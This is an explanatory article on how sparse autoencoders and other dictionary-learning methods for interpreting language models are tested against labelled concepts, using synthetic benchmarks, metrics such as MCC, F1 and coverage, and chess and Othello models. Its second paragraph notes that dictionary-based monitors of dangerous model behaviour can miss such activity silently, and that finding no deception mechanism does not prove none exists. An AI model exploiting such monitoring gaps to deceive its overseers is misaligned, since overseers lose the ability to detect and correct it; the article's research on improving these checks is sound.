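# Evaluating sparse dictionary learning against known concepts

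## What a learned dictionary is and why it needs known concepts

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that break down the internal activity of a neural network into simpler parts. A network such as a language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers. A dictionary method rewrites each list as a sum of a few building blocks from a large set learned from many such lists. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a block appears and name it, for example "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence". These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, and the best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

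Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts a learned dictionary should contain. This is the method's appeal, but it is also why the results need checking against concepts that people have already defined and labelled. The check matters for AI safety because some researchers want to use dictionaries to monitor models for dangerous behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such a monitor can miss dangerous activity, with no error message, if its parts do not reliably track the concepts they are supposed to represent. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the dictionary also does not show that the network has none.

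### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of d numbers called an activation vector. At some points within a layer, each number is the output of a single neuron, so a natural first approach to interpreting the model is to examine its neurons one by one.

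Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) with 512 neurons in the part they examined. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

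The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Properties whose directions are not exactly at right angles interfere with one another. The representation is still usable if it is sparse, meaning that few properties are present on any one input, because the interference then stays low. For example, three properties could have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, where d is 2. When only one is present, the vector points along its direction and the property is easy to read off. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when none is present.

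Superposition is still a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable parts even where there is no superposition, so finding such parts does not prove that superposition is present.

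Dictionaries rest on a second assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction and that an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which the activation vector is a plain sum with one vector per concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak form, in which this is true of only some concepts. They support the weak form with the success of linear probes (classifiers, trained with labels, that predict a concept from one weighted sum of the activation vector's entries) and of experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. Their evidence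 against the strong form is that some networks store information in nonlinear ways or spread it over several interacting subspaces.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation (how concepts add up in the vector) from linear accessibility (how precisely the next layer can read them out). If a dictionary is missing a concept, the method may have failed, or the network may not store the concept as a direction.

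### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one, which stays as it is. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and each zᵢ is a strength that is zero or positive. A latent is one direction together with its strength. The number of latents m is usually much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

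Two steps produce the approximation. The encoder computes the strengths, z = ReLU(Ex + e), where E is a learned matrix, e a learned vector, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the directions d₁ to dₘ. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

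Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers would like to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they penalise the sum of the strengths instead. The directions must also have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

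The substitution shrinks active latents. If a latent should have strength s, the loss (s − z)² + λz is smallest at z = s − λ/2, so the latent comes out too weak by λ/2 whenever it is active. The TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage because it needs no penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so at most k latents are active. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the commonly reported range for k.

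More powerful algorithms for dictionary learning exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activation vectors that the network itself cannot access.

### Codebooks

A codebook is a dictionary whose entries are either used or not used, with no strengths. In *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), these entries are vectors called codes. For each activation vector, the method finds the k codes with the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and replaces the activation vector with their unweighted sum. This suits evaluation because a code can be compared directly with a yes-or-no concept, while for a latent somebody has to decide how strong counts as "on".

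A larger difference is that an SAE leaves the finished network unchanged, whereas Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into the network and keep training it, so that it learns to work through the bottleneck. Their loss adds a reconstruction error to the network's ordinary next-token loss, and among the codes, each training step adjusts only those that were chosen. Performance was much worse when they trained only the codebooks and kept the language model fixed. Even with joint training, codebooks on the attention layers of a 410-million-parameter model lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7% with k = 8, and to 48.4% with k = 64. Concepts found this way are concepts of the altered network, and the original may not have had them.

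Later methods leave the language model frozen. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a separate encoder, codebook and decoder on the model's activation vectors, and assigns each encoded vector to its single nearest code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) applies discrete codes across layers.

### Why the training objective cannot certify concepts

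The SAE loss depends only on the activation vector, its reconstruction and the strengths, not on what the input was about. An SAE therefore learns concepts only if reconstructing activations from them gives a low loss, and a small calculation shows that other dictionaries can give a lower one.

Suppose a network's inputs are shapes that are red or blue and are circles or squares, and the network represents each of the four properties by its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. A dictionary with latents for red, blue, circle and square reconstructs every input exactly, with two latents active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with latents for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square also reconstructs every input exactly, but with one latent active at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary,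 although this network represents colour and shape separately. For a TopK SAE with k = 2, both dictionaries give the same loss, and with k = 1 only the second reconstructs every input exactly.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, lists such merging of independent concepts among the known problems with using sparsity as a target. Another is feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The "mammal" latent may then stop firing on pigs because the "pig" latent already covers them.

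Karvonen and colleagues also describe the limiting case of an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having one latent for each possible vector, pointing in exactly that direction. This lookup table would be as sparse as any active dictionary can be, but it wouldn't reveal what any two inputs have in common. Real dictionaries are finite, which keeps them away from this extreme, but which concepts appear in them depends partly on the width the researcher chooses.

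Making a dictionary wider does not let it learn every distinction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true concepts always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The solution is not unique either. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents recur. Frequent and clear latents tend to recur, while rare ones vary between runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that the choice of latents can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Their proof uses a specially constructed dictionary for which every suitable encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the inputs equally well but activates different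 latents on some share of them. They also prove that the activation strengths are very nearly determined if the combinations of latents that occur in the data are close to orthogonal and varied enough, and they propose changes to the SAE that make repeated runs more consistent.

Agreement between runs is useful because two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true concepts. But agreement is not enough, since every run in the coloured shapes example could return the same four merged latents. Nelson and colleagues measure stability because it needs no labels, and they state that recovery of the true concepts cannot be evaluated without access to those concepts.

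SAEs do find recognisable concepts. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, and in a second transformer trained from a different random start they found another whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. They could not have learned from the loss that the first latent was for Arabic script, so they had to write a rule for what counts as Arabic script, based on the character set, and compare the latent's activity with it.

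### The usual substitutes for ground truth

Nobody has such a rule for most of what a language model represents, so researchers fall back on measures that need no labels. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could serve as a test loss but found nothing satisfactory. They instead used a combination of manual inspection, the share of tokens on which latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models whose true answer they knew.

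L0 is the easiest metric to compute. It is the number of latents a person would have to read to understand one input, so it measures convenience. It does not test whether those latents are the right ones, and in the shapes example the merged dictionary has the lower L0.

Reconstruction error, often reported as the share of variance explained, measures how much of the activation vector the dictionary captures, but it doesn't test how the dictionary divides the vector into parts. On synthetic data with known directions, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions while explaining about 71% of the variance.

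A small error can still fall on something the network needs, and loss recovered is meant to catch that. Researchers replace the activation vector with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how well the model still predicts the next token. The score is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activation vector. If those losses were 3.0, 3.35 and 10, the score would be 0.95. Zeros are a generous point of comparison, since they can do a great deal of damage. And like reconstruction error, the score treats the dictionary as one block: the lookup table would get a perfect 1.

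Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs, and their comparison of over 200 SAEs supports this. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents together in a hierarchy, reconstructed somewhat worse than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. But in the usual range of L0, they did best on most of the tests of whether latents detect and separate labelled concepts.

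The remaining substitute does concern meaning. A language model reads examples of text on which a latent fires and writes a short description. It then receives new passages, some that activate the latent and some drawn at random, and uses the description to predict which ones will activate it. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions. A high score shows that the latent's behaviour can be described in words. But the score can be high even if the latent misses some occurrences of a rare concept, because random passages will rarely include them. It can also be high when the network has not learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports surprisingly similar scores for SAEs trained on transformers with learned weights and on those with random weights.

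Labelled concepts close some of these gaps. However, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labels cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small part of what a language model encodes, and so examine only a fraction of a dictionary's latents. Researchers can get a more complete set of labels from synthetic data, or from networks trained on board games, where the rules determine the labels, but then they are no longer studying the network they wanted to understand.

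### Scoring a latent against a labelled concept

Once there are labels, we can compare a latent with a concept by counting. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script latent fired. The table applies those two shares to a million tokens and assumes, for illustration, that the latent fires 1,200 times.

| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
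|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 972 | 228 | 1,200 |
| Latent silent | 328 | 998,472 | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 972 out of 1,200, or 0.81. Recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent fires, here 972 out of 1,300, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.78 here, and it is high only if both precision and recall are high. Accuracy is not useful for rare concepts, because a latent that never fires would be right on 99.87% of tokens, almost as many as this latent's 99.94%.

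All of these numbers depend on the threshold for counting a latent as firing. Of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was barely active, 25% were in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those on which its activation strength was above 5. Raising the threshold increases precision but usually lowers recall, so evaluations with different thresholds can produce different results for the same latent.

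AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the concept gets a higher strength than a randomly chosen token without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the table, it is about 0.87. AUROC does not reflect how rare the concept is. If the latent fired by mistake on 10,000 tokens instead of 228, AUROC would stay at about 0.87, but precision would drop from 0.81 to 0.09, meaning that most of the latent's firings would be errors.

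Low recall does not necessarily mean that the dictionary lacks the concept. In a set of random examples, Bricken and colleagues found that their latent for Arabic script did not fire on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), but another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

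## Tests on synthetic data with a known dictionary

The rule for Arabic script gave Bricken and colleagues labels for one concept, but synthetic data has labels for every concept because researchers write the dictionary first. They choose the true directions, decide which are active on each input and how strongly, and add the active directions, scaled by their strengths, to make activation vectors. An SAE is trained only on these vectors, so researchers can then compare it with the true dictionary to find which directions it learned and where its latents misfire. The test involves no language model, and each concept is just a direction with an on-off label for every input, without any meaning.

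Earlier synthetic tests often had fewer than ten independent concepts or were built for a single paper, which made SAE designs hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test with thousands of concepts, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation vector

The program makes each vector in five steps.

1. It decides which concepts fire. Every concept has a chosen firing probability. The program draws a number for it from the standard normal distribution, and the concept fires if the number is above a threshold that gives this probability. For a probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.64. The draws for different concepts are correlated, so some pairs fire together more often than chance and others less often, while each concept keeps its own overall rate.
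2. It applies the hierarchy. Many concepts belong to trees, and a child can fire only if its parent does, just as a golden retriever is always a dog.
3. It makes siblings exclude one another. If several children of the same parent are due to fire, the program keeps one at random and silences the rest. An animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both.
4. It sets the strengths. Each firing concept gets a strength from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and negative values become zero. The program then multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so a strong "dog" goes with a strong "golden retriever".
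5. It adds everything up: x = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N, where the dᵢ are the true directions, the cᵢ are the strengths and b is a constant vector.

Hierarchy and exclusion both remove firings, so the program raises the children's starting probabilities to compensate. If a child should fire on 2% of inputs and its parent fires on 10%, the program sets the child's starting probability to 20%, then corrects it further for the child's siblings.

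The sum in the last step has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. The data therefore satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by design, and a perfect SAE could in principle exist.

The standard setting has 16,384 random true directions in 768 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign, is about 0.15. The most common concept fires with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005. Of the concepts, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 are outside the hierarchy. On average, 34 concepts are active at once.

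Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million vectors. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 chip. They chose a dictionary narrower than the true one because they expect a language model to have more concepts than any SAE has latents.

### Mean correlation coefficient and uniqueness

To compare the learned directions with the true ones, the benchmark computes the cosine similarity of every latent's decoder direction with every true direction, ignoring sign. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true directions one to one, using the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

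MCC = (sum of the similarities of the pairs) / min(L, N)

Here L is the number of latents and N is the number of true directions. Uniqueness depends only on which true direction is closest to each latent. It is the number of different true directions that are closest to at least one latent, divided by L.

Suppose two true directions lie at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and an SAE learns directions at 0 and 40 degrees. The similarities are the cosines of the angles between them:

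| | True direction at 0° | True direction at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Latent at 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Latent at 40° | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches the latent at 40° with the true direction at 90°, so MCC is (1.00 + 0.64) / 2, or about 0.82. But both latents are closest to the true direction at 0°, so uniqueness is 0.5. The SAE has found one concept, and its other latent is a poor mixture of the two, but an MCC of 0.82 makes the dictionary look nearly right.

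MCC is also above zero for random latents, because in the standard setting a latent pointing in a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest true direction. Neither score falls when concepts are missing, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could get a perfect 1 on both while 12,288 of the 16,384 true directions had no latent.

The benchmark's third main score is F1, averaged over the latents. It treats each latent as a detector for its closest true direction and counts the latent as firing whenever its strength is above zero. In the example, it would score the latent at 40° as a second detector for the concept at 0°.

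### Results by SAE type

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts for each. The types were the standard SAE with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold.

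Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they explained relatively little of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between, with nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For all types, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

Linear probes trained with labels on the same vectors reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect the concepts. However, the comparison somewhat favours the probes. Each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise F1, while the latents' threshold was fixed at zero. The probes also covered the 4,096 most frequent concepts, which may not be the ones the latents matched most closely. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974.

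The Matryoshka SAE's result makes sense given its loss, which sums the errors from reconstructing each vector with nested sets of latents, in this case the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This pushes common, general concepts into the early latents.

Matryoshka training also discourages feature absorption. Suppose a parent and a child concept have orthogonal directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. In an ordinary SAE, one merged latent can cover the pair, which frees a latent for another concept and helps reconstruction. In a Matryoshka SAE, suppose the parent's latent is among the first 128 and the merged latent is not. The reconstruction from the first 128 then has a squared error of 2 if the parent's latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Training therefore favors keeping the parent's latent active whenever the parent is present, as in the true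 dictionary. The SAE then can't free latents by merging, which is probably part of why its full reconstruction is worse.

Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time. The SAE takes the latent that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has chosen k latents. This is more flexible than a standard encoder, which computes all the strengths at once. To find out how the SAEs used this flexibility, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, without learning the directions themselves.

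The SAE types mostly ranked in the same order when the correlations, firing rates, spread of strengths and tree depth changed. But standard L1 SAEs had the best MCC when strengths varied a lot, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.

### Why training can settle on a wrong dictionary

SynthSAEBench only measures failures. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) derives such failures by analysing the training loss, and also tests SAEs on a simpler synthetic dataset, the Linear Representation Bench.

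Tang and colleagues' theory starts with data so sparse that concepts nearly always appear alone. The loss is then approximately the sum of the errors in reconstructing each concept's direction by itself. This sum is zero exactly when every direction is reconstructed perfectly. When there are more latents than concepts, many encoder-decoder pairs achieve this, including some that contain none of the true directions. Tang and colleagues give an example with four concepts in which the loss is almost zero but the learned directions are rotated away from the true ones.

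Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero. Suppose there are two concepts, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent fires at strength 1 for either concept and has the decoder direction (½, ½). The second never fires. The squared error is ¼ + ¼ for each concept, so the total is 1.

Changing the decoder alone doesn't help, because (½, ½) is already the best single direction for both concepts. Changing the encoder alone doesn't help either, because 1 is already the best strength for that direction. The second latent gets no correction because it never fires. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every grouping of concepts onto latents that an encoder can produce, as long as each concept belongs to exactly one group and at least one group has more than one concept.

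If the first latent has instead learned (1, 0) perfectly and doesn't respond to the second concept, the total error is 0 + 1, which is also 1. As long as the second latent stays inactive, the loss doesn't distinguish a latent that represents one concept from one that mixes two.

A common remedy is to restart latents that never fire. When Tang and colleagues did this with an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower. This supports the idea that training had been stuck, but it isn't evidence that the new latents were correct, because nobody knows Llama's true dictionary.

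The Linear Representation Bench has 1,000 true directions in 768 dimensions, and each concept is absent from about 99% of inputs. The dictionaries have 16,000 latents, far more than necessary. Tang and colleagues count a true direction as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a similarity above 0.95 with it (an angle below about 18 degrees). They also tried a fix called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards true directions supplied by the researcher. The scores exclude the supplied directions.

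| Method | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Mean best similarity, no anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK SAE | 84.90% | 87.63% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.80% | 89.38% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 83.70% | 87.32% | 0.982 |
| Transcoder | 23.60% | 25.05% | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.42% | 57.71% | 0.940 |

A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts a network component's output from its input. A crosscoder shares one dictionary across several sets of activation vectors, such as those of different layers.

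Recovery counts the true directions that the dictionary finds, so it falls when concepts are missing. But it doesn't account for surplus latents, so at least 15,000 of the 16,000 latents could point anywhere without lowering the score.

The JumpReLU result is hard to reconcile with SynthSAEBench, where JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored almost equally. Here, JumpReLU recovers nothing, while BatchTopK recovers 85%. The datasets, scores and training all differ. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data and adjusted the sparsity penalty automatically during training to reach a target L0. A JumpReLU score therefore reflects one way of training it, so a low score on one benchmark isn't good evidence against the design.

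Anchoring helps only a little on synthetic data, even when the anchors are the true directions. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so researchers have to find substitutes. For CLIP, a model that represents images and text, Tang and colleagues used the average vectors of 30 image classes as anchors. This raised the share of class averages with a matching latent from 0% to about 24%. Class averages are easy to compute, but CLIP may not use them as directions.

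### What each SAE design assumes about concepts

The result of a synthetic test also depends on how well the data suit the SAE. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out the assumptions about data built into different encoders. They examine each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which it fires. A latent tracks a concept only if this region contains the vectors with the concept and excludes the others.

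In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent fires when one weighted sum of the vector's entries is large enough. Its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if that concept is linearly separable from the rest. For example, no single flat boundary can isolate a concept that is present when the value along some direction is between 1 and 2, but absent at 0.5 and at 3.

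In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on the values of the other latents. This allows receptive fields with more complicated shapes. Hindupur and colleagues find that TopK suits concepts separated by angle. A TopK SAE still wouldn't isolate the concept between 1 and 2 if its encoder had no constant terms, because stretching a vector doesn't change which latents rank highest. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for some concepts than for others.

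Real concepts may break both kinds of assumption. For instance, language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, while other concepts need only one direction. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle concepts that aren't linearly separable and concepts of different dimensions. They report that it finds concepts that other types of SAE miss, but conclude that no single design will be best for all data.

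A benchmark whose data had exactly k active concepts on every input would give TopK an advantage. SynthSAEBench avoids this particular bias by varying the number of active concepts, but each of its concepts is still a single direction.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model concepts as manifolds rather than single directions. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings, such as a circle for the days of the week or a curve for temperature. Each synthetic activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds, plus noise. They used eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six variants of each. They placed all 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents.

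MCC doesn't work for a manifold such as a circle, which has no single true direction to compare a latent with. Bhalla and colleagues instead say that an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, accurately reconstructs every point on it. They measured how much variance the best group of that size could explain.

Capture was best when k was about 4. With a smaller k, the SAE shattered the manifolds, using almost separate sets of latents for different regions of each one. With a larger k, it spread each manifold over many overlapping latents, an effect called dilution.

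They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The SAEs had diluted manifolds such as years, colours and days of the week, since reconstruction kept improving with many more latents than should have been enough. For years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

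Evaluations based on yes-or-no concepts can miss whether a dictionary captures a whole structure, such as a circle representing the days of the week. If the labelled concept is "Wednesday", a latent that fires only on Wednesdays is a perfect match, although it covers only one piece of the circle. A small group of latents that together captured the whole circle might contain no latent for any single day, and would score badly.

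Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the groups afterwards by looking at which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. On synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds. On Llama, comparing firing patterns separated the groups for colours, days and temperature, but comparing decoder directions did not. They still describe this as an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

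### Are these tests a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the hypothesis.

The argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder for an SAE than a real model's activation vectors, and in one respect they may be harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even trillions of concepts would overlap less in a modern language model, which has many more dimensions, than the 16,384 directions do here. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of concepts, the correlations or the hierarchy. An SAE could therefore fail this test but do better on a real model.

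The SAEs also had only one latent for every four concepts, which rewards mixing concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem a good SAE should solve. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give some reason to think it can be solved. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that a dictionary that is too small can still approximately recover the most common true directions if its sparsity is right, its loss is close to the best possible and the data are well behaved. They also trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This fits the theory, although matching latents could also share the same mistake.

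A perfect score on SynthSAEBench would not show that a language model stores its concepts as single directions, and Bhalla and colleagues' results on Llama suggest that a model doesn't always do so. A perfect score also would not show that an SAE's latents match human-defined concepts, because the synthetic concepts have no meaning.

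## Tests on models trained on games and automata

Transformers trained on records of a process whose state a program can compute, such as a board game, are a middle ground between synthetic vectors and language models trained on ordinary text. Nobody knows the network's true directions, but a program can label every input exactly.

### Two networks that track a board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced the coverage measure in this setting, a year before SAEBench. They used two existing transformers of the same design, with 8 layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. One was trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. A program generated these games by choosing random legal moves, and each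 token is the square of one move. The other was trained on 16 million chess games between people, written in the usual notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3") with one character per token.

Neither network receives the board as input, so the test relies on the assumption that both have learned to track it. Karvonen defends this assumption as reasonable, though not certain, in a blog post, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time and the Othello network 99.99%, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. Linear probes recover over 99% of the board from the activation vectors, and researchers can use the probes' directions to change the board that the network acts on.

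Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each game on the activation vectors after the sixth layer. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

### Board properties as concepts

The concepts are board-state properties, functions that take a board and return yes or no. For chess there are 768 properties, such as "white knight on f3", one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. For Othello there are 128, one for each combination of 64 squares and two disc colours.

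For chess, the researchers also picked a set of strategy properties by hand, guided by earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. Twelve describe the whole board, such as whether the player to move is in check, has a bishop pair or could capture the queen. Two more concepts each have one property per square, covering whether the opponent threatens that square and whether the player can legally move there. Othello has no strategy properties because its network learned from random play.

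The choice of labels has a large effect on the scores because both networks represent pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of white and black. One latent fired for a knight on e7 when it was white's turn and on e2 when it was black's turn. It probably represents an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. With colour labels, this latent would look like a poor detector of two unrelated properties. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored only positions where white was about to move, so that "mine" always meant white.

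Second, they did not score chess pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces are still there, so a latent that tracks only the move number can predict them. The network has computed very little about the board by its first layer, yet an SAE trained on that layer had a reconstruction score (explained below) of 0.52 with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

### The coverage formula

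Coverage is high if the dictionary has a good single latent for each property. Each latent's strength has to become a yes or no first, so Karvonen and colleagues find its maximum over a large sample and count the latent as on when its strength is above a fraction t of that maximum. Then they compute F1 for every pairing of a latent with a property, keep the best latent for each property, and average:

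Coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ over g in G of [ max over i and t of F1(latent i at threshold t, property g) ]

Here G is the set of properties and |G| is their number. The thresholds run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The formula lets each property have its own threshold, but the accompanying text describes trying each threshold on the whole dictionary and keeping the best overall score. The method in the text never gives a higher score than the formula.

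Coverage is 1 if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. Latents that match no property do not lower it. Other studies use the same name for different formulas.

### The reconstruction rule

The second measure, board reconstruction, tests in three steps whether a person could work out the whole board from the active latents.

1. On 1,000 training games, label each latent with every property that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. A latent can have several labels or none.
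2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds if at least one latent with that label is on.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, compute F1 for each position, and average over positions.

Latents do not need high recall here. An earlier search of an Othello network required both high precision and high recall, and found latents for only 33 of 192 square states (three per square, counting "empty"). Karvonen and colleagues dropped the recall requirement partly because chess experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces much better than random ones. A network might likewise store common arrangements, and a latent for an arrangement would have high precision for each piece in it.

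### One square worked through

In one chess SAE, a white knight was on f3 in 98% of the positions where latent 172 was active at all, and in 100% of those where its activation was above a fifth of its maximum. Karvonen doesn't give the latent's recall. If, for example, the knight were on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions and the latent fired on 100 positions, 98 of them correctly, its recall would be 98/400, or about 0.25, and its F1 would be about 0.39.

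Now suppose that three other latents do equally well, each on a different set of positions. For coverage, this changes nothing, since the best single latent still has an F1 of 0.39. For reconstruction, all four latents get the label, and together they fire on 400 positions, 392 of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.98. (The real measure pools all the squares of a board before computing F1.)

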